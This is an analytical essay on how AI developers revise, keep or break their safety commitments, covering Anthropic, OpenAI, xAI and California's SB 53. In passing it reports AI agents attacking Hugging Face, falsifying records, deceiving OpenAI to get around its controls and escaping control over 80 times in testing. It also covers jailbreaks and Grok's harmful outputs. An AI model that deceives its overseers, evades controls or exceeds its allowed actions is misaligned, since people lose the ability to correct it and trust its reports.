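Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for improving its protections. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the dangers of its released models and of any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Karnofsky expects these to do more good than the promise did, because people work harder towards a goal that is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a five-kilometre run, in which a runner goes faster by trying for a personal best than for a world record.

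Karnofsky's best evidence is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The old policy required strong protection against jailbreaks that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate to achieve this, and he believes it would not have happened without something like the policy. He also describes colleagues deciding whether to loosen a protection and realising they would have to explain the change in the next public report.

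Those improvements happened while the promise to pause was in force, so they can't show that goals work as well without such a promise. Karnofsky thinks most of the motivation came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders supported the goal. He may be right, but he calls the strength of the new system an open question.

The new documents are also easy to change. Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress on them. It says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot meet it, a sensible rule that is hard for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, the fourth revision in under five months. Frequent revisions do not necessarily weaken a policy, and Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for several of the new versions, so anyone can check what changed in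 those.

The strongest objection is that Anthropic could have published the documents and kept the promise. Karnofsky replies that staff would have had two conflicting plans, one based on what was achievable and one on what would make the risk very low. He admits that the conflict is smaller for the Risk Reports, though he thinks the old thresholds would have distorted those too. His reply explains why Anthropic might have wanted to replace its list of required safeguards. It is a less convincing reason to give up any firm duty to stop, because Anthropic could have kept a simpler one for extreme cases.

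Unlike the old promise, the reports let outsiders examine Anthropic's reasoning. METR could criticise that reasoning because the company had written it down and let METR see the private version. This helps outsiders find out whether a model is dangerous, but it does not oblige Anthropic to act if it is. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks about the consequence for other developers: if Anthropic can't make the commitment, "why should anyone else?"

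### How OpenAI has changed its framework

OpenAI addressed competition in April 2025 by giving itself permission to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By default, OpenAI's safeguards stay in force, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay a highly capable model unless it has good evidence about its competitors. Developers know little about one another's protections, so these defaults will often determine what happens. OpenAI's clause therefore gave up less on paper than Anthropic's revision did, but the difference could be small in practice because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable.

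OpenAI made a less noticeable change at the same time. It had previously tracked "model autonomy" as a main risk category. In the April version, OpenAI kept self-improvement as a main category but moved long-range autonomy to a list of areas for further research, because it did not yet understand the threat well enough. Long-range autonomy therefore no longer had its own threshold. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex the next February was mainly about this ability.

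A harder test of the framework came on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion only the night before. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would change the framework, which press reports called a rewrite. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, explained that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the company's newest systems. OpenAI used the milder word "evolve" and said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one.

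OpenAI continued to apply its existing framework after announcing new rules, and on 1 September it formally placed Astra at that framework's Critical level. This counts against reading the announcement as a retreat, although a developer backing away from its commitments would also announce new rules just as the old ones began to constrain it.

It is less clear whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. By 18 August, many Astra projects were still on hold, but some training and testing continued under new security requirements. OpenAI complied if those requirements counted as the safeguards the framework required it to specify; otherwise, it should have stopped everything. The framework did not define the Critical standard in advance, so OpenAI could decide what met it.

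OpenAI's later publications point towards stricter rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. These guidelines also cover how developers should investigate a model that misbehaves, whereas the old framework concentrated on what a model could do. In November, OpenAI described protections from early research to public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

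Guidelines, however, are easier to abandon than a framework. OpenAI called full safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) an "aspirational north star", and at the end of September it was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules. The wording of that framework matters more than the posts. OpenAI will have strengthened its commitments if the framework keeps a duty to halt, but it will have made much the same trade as Anthropic if the framework replaces that duty with a requirement to write a document.

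### Telling an honest revision from a retreat

An honest revision responds to something the developer has learned, while a retreat responds to the cost of keeping the promise. Outsiders cannot see the motive, but five tests can help:

- *Did the developer give notice before the rule applied?* The temptation to escape is strongest when a model is ready and the rule stands in its way.
- *Are the reasons new?* If the developer knew them when it made the promise, they should have affected the promise then.
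- *Is the replacement as strong?* A developer that has found a better way to reduce a risk should be willing to bind itself to it just as firmly.
- *Did anyone outside agree?* People who lose protection under the change are less likely than the developer to accept a weak excuse.
- *Did the developer obey the old rule until it replaced it?* If not, the revision may simply be covering up a breach.

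| Test | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before the top thresholds applied, but none to the public | Before its tests found severe risks | Only after Astra might have reached Critical |
| New reasons | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Equal replacement | No for pausing, better for information | Weaker if a rival is reckless | Depends on the new framework |
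| Outside agreement | No | None known | Outside advice promised |
| Old rule obeyed | Apparently | Unclear | Mostly, but open to dispute |

By these tests, Anthropic's revision was a retreat from its promise to pause, though it was made openly and had some honest reasons behind it. OpenAI's April 2025 clause was a smaller retreat. OpenAI's current revision looks better so far, but it is unfinished, so it has not yet required OpenAI to give anything up.

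Both companies do badly on outside agreement. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is more independent than management, but it is part of Anthropic's structure, and the policy gives it no veto over changes. Some outsiders commented privately on drafts of version 3.0, but Anthropic did not need their consent. OpenAI says it intends to involve external organisations, which could mean anything from a brief consultation to real influence over the decision.

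An earlier revision by Anthropic shows why notice matters. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal them, and it brought the standard into force the same month. *What could be more topical on the EAF* lists this among several changes that it accuses Anthropic of making quietly. The accusation is not entirely fair, because Anthropic recorded the change in its policy and gave reasons, including that few employees could carry out such a theft. But Karnofsky now says that stopping those employees would have been unrealistic in the time available, and lowering a target just before it has to be met invites the suspicion that the developer was going to miss it.

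The tests of notice and new reasons sometimes conflict. A developer that waits to revise a rule gathers more evidence about whether the rule is wrong, but its motives become harder to trust as the temptation to break the rule gets closer. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed to escape it. He decided against this partly because a last-minute change would have suggested to other developers that they could scrap a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. His concern is reasonable, and the test of notice favours his choice, though the test of new reasons does not.

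There is also no common measure for comparing commitments of different kinds, such as a promise to pause and a series of Risk Reports. It is more useful to judge the replacement by the old rule's purpose. Anthropic's new policy is an improvement if the old rule was mainly meant to inform the public, but publishing reports does not replace a rule meant to stop the company from training a model it could not control.

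The tests also suit weakened rules better than strengthened ones. When a developer tightens a rule after an accident, outsiders have little reason to demand six months' notice or anyone's consent. Cases like OpenAI's, in which a developer adds new duties while reconsidering an old one, are difficult. Judging each duty separately is safest, because ten new monitoring requirements can distract from the loss of a single duty to stop.

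A developer that wants people to believe its promises could make them harder to revise. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect. It could instead wait six months after publishing any weaker rule before applying it, while applying stricter rules at once. This would give staff, customers and regulators time to object, and a developer facing an immediate and expensive pause could not avoid it by announcing a weaker rule. The developer could still abolish the waiting period, unless doing so required the agreement of someone it did not control.

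## New pledges from developers that have lapsed before

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all made new safety commitments after breaking, weakening or disputing earlier ones. Anyone judging a new pledge has to decide how much the developer's earlier lapses should count against it. Ignoring them would reward developers for making promises too freely, but never believing those developers again would give them little reason to improve.

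### How trust recovers

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies: Restoring violated trust*, tested whether people regain trust in someone who has let them down. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game. In each round, they could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing it tripled it to $18, and the partner supposedly chose how much to return. There was no real partner, and the researchers had decided in advance to return nothing in the first two rounds and half the money in the other five.

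The partner also lied to half the participants, writing before each of the first two rounds that it would return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent some participants a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each message changed the share of participants who passed their money, compared with participants who received no messages.

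| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology only | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Earlier lies only | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

The promise worked at once, but participants who received no promise caught up as they saw the partner return the money. The apology's effects were small enough to be due to chance. The apology contained no explanation or offer of compensation, so a fuller one might have had more effect.

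The lies made no difference in the third round, when most people in both groups kept their money. After that, trust recovered much less among participants who had been lied to. The lies also made the later promise less effective. It increased passing in the third round by only about 7 points when the partner had lied before.

Lying would still have paid for a while. On average, a lying partner would have earned $3.57 more per round than an equally selfish but silent one in the first two rounds, and $2.53 less per round in the next four. The later losses would have erased the early gain in about three rounds. A manager who expects to leave the company soon might accept that trade.

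The experiment probably makes regaining trust look easier than it is for an AI developer. Participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money, whereas outsiders often cannot see whether a developer has kept its word. The partner also never lapsed again. The researchers suggest that a second betrayal, after trust has recovered, may do far more damage than the first, but they did not test this. At Uber, a third apology for a late ride reduced customers' spending, which is consistent with their suggestion.

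### How far a second lapse should lower an estimate

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a developer broke a commitment and then paid for an expensive repair, which raised an outsider's estimate of the probability that it was committed from 50% to 80%. Suppose the developer lapses again within a year, as 10% of committed developers and 50% of indifferent ones would.

Of 100 developers in this position, 80 are committed and 20 are indifferent. Eight of the committed developers and ten of the indifferent ones lapse again. Since 8 of the 18 that lapse are committed, a second lapse lowers the estimated probability that a developer is committed from 80% to 44%, below where it was before the repair.

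The answer depends heavily on what kind of lapse it is. The numbers in this table are invented, like those in the example.

| What happens after the repair | Committed developers | Indifferent developers | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated technical fault | 20% | 30% | 73% |
| A typical second lapse | 10% | 50% | 44% |
| The failure that the repair should have prevented | 4% | 40% | 29% |
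| A lie about having made the repair | 1% | 20% | 17% |
| No lapse | 90% | 50% | 88% |

A repeat of the same failure is stronger evidence against a developer's commitment than an unrelated fault, because a committed developer would have had a warning and a reason to fix the cause. This holds only if the cause is fixable. Nobody knows how to make a chatbot immune to every jailbreak, so even a committed developer will suffer repeated ones, and another should only slightly lower confidence in the developer's commitment.

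Outsiders should also check when each lapse happened, because one that happened before the repair but came to light afterwards does not show that the repair failed. They should also count two news stories about the effects of one mistake as a single lapse.

A developer can recover from the second lapse. With the same figures, three years without another lapse would raise the estimate from 44% to 82%. But those years are much weaker evidence if the promise was easy to keep. If 99% of committed developers and 95% of indifferent ones would keep it in a given year, the same recovery would take about 40 years.

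### Grok's failures and xAI's explanations

xAI's chatbot Grok has an unusually public record because it replies to people on X, Elon Musk's social network, where anyone can see its mistakes. Similar mistakes in another company's private chats might never come to light, so a count of incidents alone would be unfair to xAI. Its explanations and repairs are a better test.

In February 2025, users found that Grok was ignoring sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee for the instruction to ignore them, and the company removed it, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI.

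On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not name the person who made it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts with a log of changes, stop employees from altering them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok day and night.

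Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said a code update on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI removed the old code, reworked the whole system and published the new prompt. The company apologised "deeply" and called it an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, but it was Grok's third public failure in six months.

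xAI's next major failure came in December 2025, when it gave all users tools to generate and edit images, and people used them to undress women and children. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers who found that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. On 4 January, xAI warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. It also restricted the tools to paying customers. On 15 January, it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Investigators then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and share them on X.

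IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform. Leaving old images online is a different failure from making new ones, but both suggest weak enforcement. In August, users exploited a loophole involving their profile descriptions to make Grok post offensive messages, according to another IBTimes UK report. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes a technical glitch that made Grok give nonsensical answers the same month. The glitch is almost no evidence about xAI's commitment to safety.

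| xAI's repair | Later failure | Should the repair have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: undo one change to the prompt | Another unauthorised change in May | No, it dealt only with the first change |
| May 2025: review every change to the prompt | Old instructions returned through a code update in July | Only if the review covered that code |
| May 2025: monitor Grok day and night | Old instructions stayed active for 16 hours in July | No, but it should have ended it sooner |
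| July 2025: remove old code and rework the system | Users exploited profile descriptions in August 2026 | Unclear, since this may have been a new trick |
| January 2026: block certain edits by Grok's account on X | Users made similar images in the Grok app | Not as worded, but it should have covered the app |

xAI deserves credit for publishing Grok's prompts. This was a checkable repair, and it gave outsiders evidence they later used against the company. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Virginia quoted published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage, according to KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

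xAI's explanation in July 2025 was also more specific than most. The company had experimented with the prompt to find which lines caused the behaviour, and it published them, as Willison (2025) records. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". But publishing a prompt helps only if it matches what the chatbot actually receives, and by xAI's own account, an update had added old instructions by accident.

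xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. Musk, however, wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Both explanations could be partly right, because a prompt can bring out tendencies that a model learned in training. If so, removing a few lines from the prompt would not have fully fixed the problem.

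xAI's explanations have something in common. It blamed a former OpenAI employee in February, an unnamed employee in May, old code in July and its users the following January. Any one of these explanations could be true, but none of them holds the company's managers responsible. Managers decide how many people can change a prompt, how thoroughly staff test an update and which tools to release.

The image scandal is the hardest to explain as an accident. xAI chose to release the tools to everyone, then blocked one way of misusing them while leaving another open. Masnick and Bode of the technology blog Techdirt write that Musk joined the trend by asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of someone in a bikini, and replied "perfect". Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The company replied that it had acted promptly when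 "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

On this record, xAI's promises to publish something are fairly believable, but its promises that a failure will not happen again are much less so. Even what it does publish may come late, as its safety framework did. xAI also exceeded its own limit on lying six days after publishing it, so the problem extends beyond Grok's posts and pictures.

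### How well companies kept the White House pledges

A company's record is easier to judge against a base rate, meaning how often companies in general keep similar promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to score companies on the 2023 pledges. It covers 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in 2024, but not xAI.

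The researchers turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults. A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They disagreed on 24% of the 480 scores, which shows how vague some of the pledges were, and settled those with their colleagues.

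The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so these scores don't measure the share of promises that companies kept. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The low score for model weights could therefore reflect poor security, secrecy or both. But some companies described their measures, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

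The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produced either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't measure whether a company did anything it would not have done without the pledges.

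### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine developers on what they were doing at the time, whether or not they had promised to do it. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven reviewers each graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades for an overall score, on a scale where 4.3 is an A+.

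| Developer | White House pledges, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 76.7% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Not scored | F (0.65) |

Both projects put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both relied largely on what companies chose to publish. The institute also used news reports and a survey, but it could not verify what companies told it. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, did not answer the survey.

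The institute campaigns on AI risk, and two of its indicators reflect its own activities or views: whether a company answered its survey, and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably decline both. If reviewers gave every indicator in that area equal weight, the two would make up about 3% of the overall grade. Getting an A+ instead of an F on both would raise a company's score by only 0.14 points, which would turn xAI's F into a D− but would not move it up the ranking.

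The choice of areas probably has a larger effect. Preparation for existential threats makes up a sixth of the grade, and no company scored above a D+ on it. Someone who thinks such threats are unlikely would give it less weight, which would raise the leading companies' grades. The index is therefore more useful for comparing developers, or for tracking one over time, than for deciding whether a C is good enough.

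### Which record to use

The best guide to a new promise is usually how the developer has handled promises of the same type. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published the reports it had promised. In May 2025, it said it would shelve models over problems with their behaviour, and in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason. Yet it appears to have dropped its promise of computing power for superalignment. Anthropic has published its risk reports but gave up its promise to pause. Developers seem to keep promises to publish better than promises that require giving up money, computing power or time. This fits Schniter and Sheremeta's experiment, in which the size of someone's first shortfall was the best predictor of the second.

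The industry's record helps outsiders judge a pledge when the developer is new or has never made that type of promise. That record is poor for promises to pause. The institute graded five developers that have published safety frameworks and found that four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. A new developer that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do should expect outsiders to doubt the promise.

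One way to combine the two records is to treat the industry's as a number of imaginary promises by the same developer. If the industry keeps a share *p* of such promises, and the developer has kept *k* out of *n*, the estimated chance that it will keep the next one is

(*m* × *p* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*),

where *m* is the number of imaginary promises. Suppose the industry keeps 60%, *m* is 10, and the developer has kept one promise out of four. The estimate is 7/14, or 50%. If the developer had kept 5 out of 20, which is the same proportion, the estimate would fall to 11/30, or 37%, because its own longer record would count for more. Someone who thinks developers differ greatly from one another should choose a smaller *m*. Nobody has measured *p* well for AI safety commitments, and the 53% average for the White House pledges is not a substitute, since it partly measures disclosure.

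When judging a new pledge, evidence about the people in charge can matter more than which company made it. A new chief executive may deserve to be judged afresh, although the company's old contracts, software and pay schemes can still cause the same failures. Altman still runs OpenAI, but several of the people responsible for carrying out its safety promises have left, so a promise that depends on their skills is less certain than one that depends on his approval.

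xAI has changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence, but it is still one of Musk's companies, so its record should follow it. The evidence about its leadership may also grow. In October 2026, a former engineer told a New York City Council hearing about safety risks involving Grok and said xAI had wrongfully dismissed him, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*. He has a personal dispute with the company, but he also saw it from the inside. On 1 December, New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as his companies. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, reports that the state alleges repeated warnings about inadequate safeguards. If it can prove that those warnings reached Musk, they will be relevant to safety promises from any company he runs.

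## Commitments with legal force

Even a developer with a poor record can make a believable promise if breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it. The developer can't easily arrange this alone, because it can usually rewrite its own rules. A law can add a penalty that the developer can't cancel. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty and how likely the state is to impose it.

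### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. A large developer must:

- *Publish a safety framework and follow it.* The framework has to cover catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
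- *Report on each new model.* By the day of release, the developer must publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework and their results.
- *Avoid misleading statements* about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
- *Report critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

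The penalty for failing in any of these duties is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

Under the rule on misleading statements, a developer that falsely claims to have followed its framework now risks a penalty in addition to the one for the original lapse. But the good-faith exemption favours developers with vague frameworks, because they can more easily argue that their reading was reasonable.

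The duty to report incidents is narrow. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would be reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified records, so OpenAI may have had to report the attack. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported it, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

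SB 53 also does little to stop developers from weakening their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly, but the developer doesn't need anyone's permission to drop it. The law requires developers to describe their approach to outside assessment, but doesn't require an outside assessment.

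New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, which makes a second lapse somewhat more expensive. In the EU, signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so the maximum fine grows with the company. The EU's regulator also has access to more information than the public does. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code, provides for outside evaluators to have access to a developer's most capable models, including versions with few safeguards.

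### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For all of these except manipulation, it defines three tiers of increasing danger.

The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year by failing to publish required risk assessments. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had not assigned tiers to a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

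The framework's wording gives OpenAI some discretion over whether to use risk tiers and whether to publish them. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promised to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but did not say that the details would include the tier. It has not defined any tiers for manipulation, so it had none to publish for that risk.

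For cyberattacks, the omission makes little practical difference. OpenAI had already announced that Astra was at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, and the description of Tier 3 closely matches that level.

The allegation is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it currently estimates how severe and how likely this risk is, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a summary of such assessments. If OpenAI assessed this risk, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't assess the risk, it seems to have ignored its own framework. Forlini found no section in OpenAI's system cards corresponding to any of the four categories, though OpenAI might argue that other safety tests in the cards amount to a summary.

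OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This response does not explain why the tiers were missing. The Midas Project also notes that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, although its self-improvement category overlaps with that risk.

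Whether OpenAI broke this commitment is open to dispute. The critics are probably right that OpenAI owed the public an assessment of loss of control, but the claim that it had to publish a tier in every category goes beyond the text. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing a page for each model that gives the tier or explains why it did not use one.

### How California has responded

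California has acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not over the missing tiers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August. The state served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

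On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and, without proper oversight, tested models it knew to be dangerous. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

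SB 53 could still matter to the case, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. But the state's choice of older laws suggests that SB 53 would have been harder to use. Bonta may have found it simpler to argue that OpenAI endangered the public than to argue over what "where appropriate and practicable" means.

The state says OpenAI admitted during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Anyone judging OpenAI's correction would want to know that number and what counts as losing control. A regulator's power to demand answers may therefore be more useful to outsiders than the fine.

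That power has limits too. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) describes the state's complaint that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If a court agrees, this would be strong evidence against OpenAI's claims of candour, because a developer that wants to show it has changed has good reason to cooperate with investigators. OpenAI may instead have thought the demands were too broad.

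### What a violation costs

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is small compared with the revenue of a leading developer. The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Because that figure isn't split by company, the last row of the table uses the average of the two. The middle row uses a rate Gallagher reported for Anthropic earlier that year.

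| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Time to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the law's threshold) | $1.4 million | 17.5 hours |
| $20 billion (Anthropic, early 2026) | $55 million | 26 minutes |
| $50 billion (average of OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026) | $137 million | 11 minutes |

A developer also has to consider the chance that the state will act. Suppose it commits three violations and expects a 10% chance of paying the maximum of $1 million for each. The expected penalty is 3 × $1 million × 10%, or $300,000, which is about three minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Even if the state were certain to act, the $3 million penalty would equal only about half an hour of revenue.

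Comparing the penalty with what the company saves by breaking the promise is more useful than comparing it with revenue, because a lapse does not earn the company a whole day's sales. Suppose finishing a promised safety test would delay a new model by a week, and the model would raise revenue by 5%. The delay would cost a company of this size about $48 million. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would not deter a company that cared only about money.

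The same fine could be enough to make a company publish information. If working out and publishing a risk tier takes $50,000 of staff time, and not publishing carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, publishing costs half the expected fine of $100,000. SB 53 therefore makes promises to disclose information more believable, but it adds little credibility to promises to hold back a product.

On these numbers, OpenAI should have published the tiers. It may have believed that its framework did not require this, or that the state was very unlikely to act. Announcing that a model was at Tier 2 for loss of control might also have been embarrassing soon after the Hugging Face attack, because by OpenAI's definition such a model can reliably evade detection. No public evidence shows which of these reasons, if any, is right.

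Older laws may be a bigger threat. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each person a company misled as a separate violation. The penalty for misleading 400 customers could therefore match the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and ChatGPT has many millions of users. Courts have discretion over the total, so a penalty near the theoretical maximum is unlikely. Lawsuits also bring legal fees, bad publicity and the risk that internal documents become public.

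### Why the binding document says less

Under SB 53, the state could fine a company for breaking any firm promise it adds to its framework, so a vague document is safer for the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep one document for legal compliance and another for their own safety policy.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. It defines risk tiers and covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it attaches no binding safeguards to the tiers.

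Anthropic had written that SB 53 ensured companies could not abandon their transparency practices "quietly". That was accurate, but the law did not protect Anthropic's promise to pause, which was part of its voluntary policy. The company openly dropped that promise less than two months after the law took effect.

OpenAI's binding document is broader than its Preparedness Framework in some ways. It covers manipulation and loss of control, and it rules out releasing a model if the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels". But OpenAI decides what is acceptable using "holistic judgment". The document doesn't tie particular safeguards to its tiers, and it lacks the Preparedness Framework's explicit instruction to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI's commitments under the EU Code are the only ones that promise a plan to put things right if it finds that it has not followed its framework.

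The companies have reasonable explanations for keeping two documents. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. In the July version, Anthropic added that it wanted to keep the policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophe, not expand it to cover every legal duty. OpenAI (2026) likewise says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The framework also defines catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on how much computing power went into a model.

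These reasons justify a separate document for legal paperwork, but not leaving the most demanding promises out of it. A company could copy a duty to halt into its binding framework in one sentence. Companies might object that this would punish them for promising more than their competitors. The objection is valid, because a developer with an ambitious framework can break the law by doing something that a developer with a weak framework can legally do.

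Developers probably worry less about a fine as small as $1 million than about a court finding that they broke the law, which could hurt them with customers, investors and other regulators. Their binding documents contain few commitments, which is some evidence that legal force matters to them even if the fine does not. Outsiders can therefore put more trust in a promise if the company is willing to include it in the document that a court can enforce.

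A promise in a voluntary policy can still have some legal force. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A developer that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could break that rule. But it could still drop the policy, as long as it was honest about doing so.

In August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, though it had lobbied against the law the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity during development and monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test models. Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, said such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a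 similar point in 2025, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

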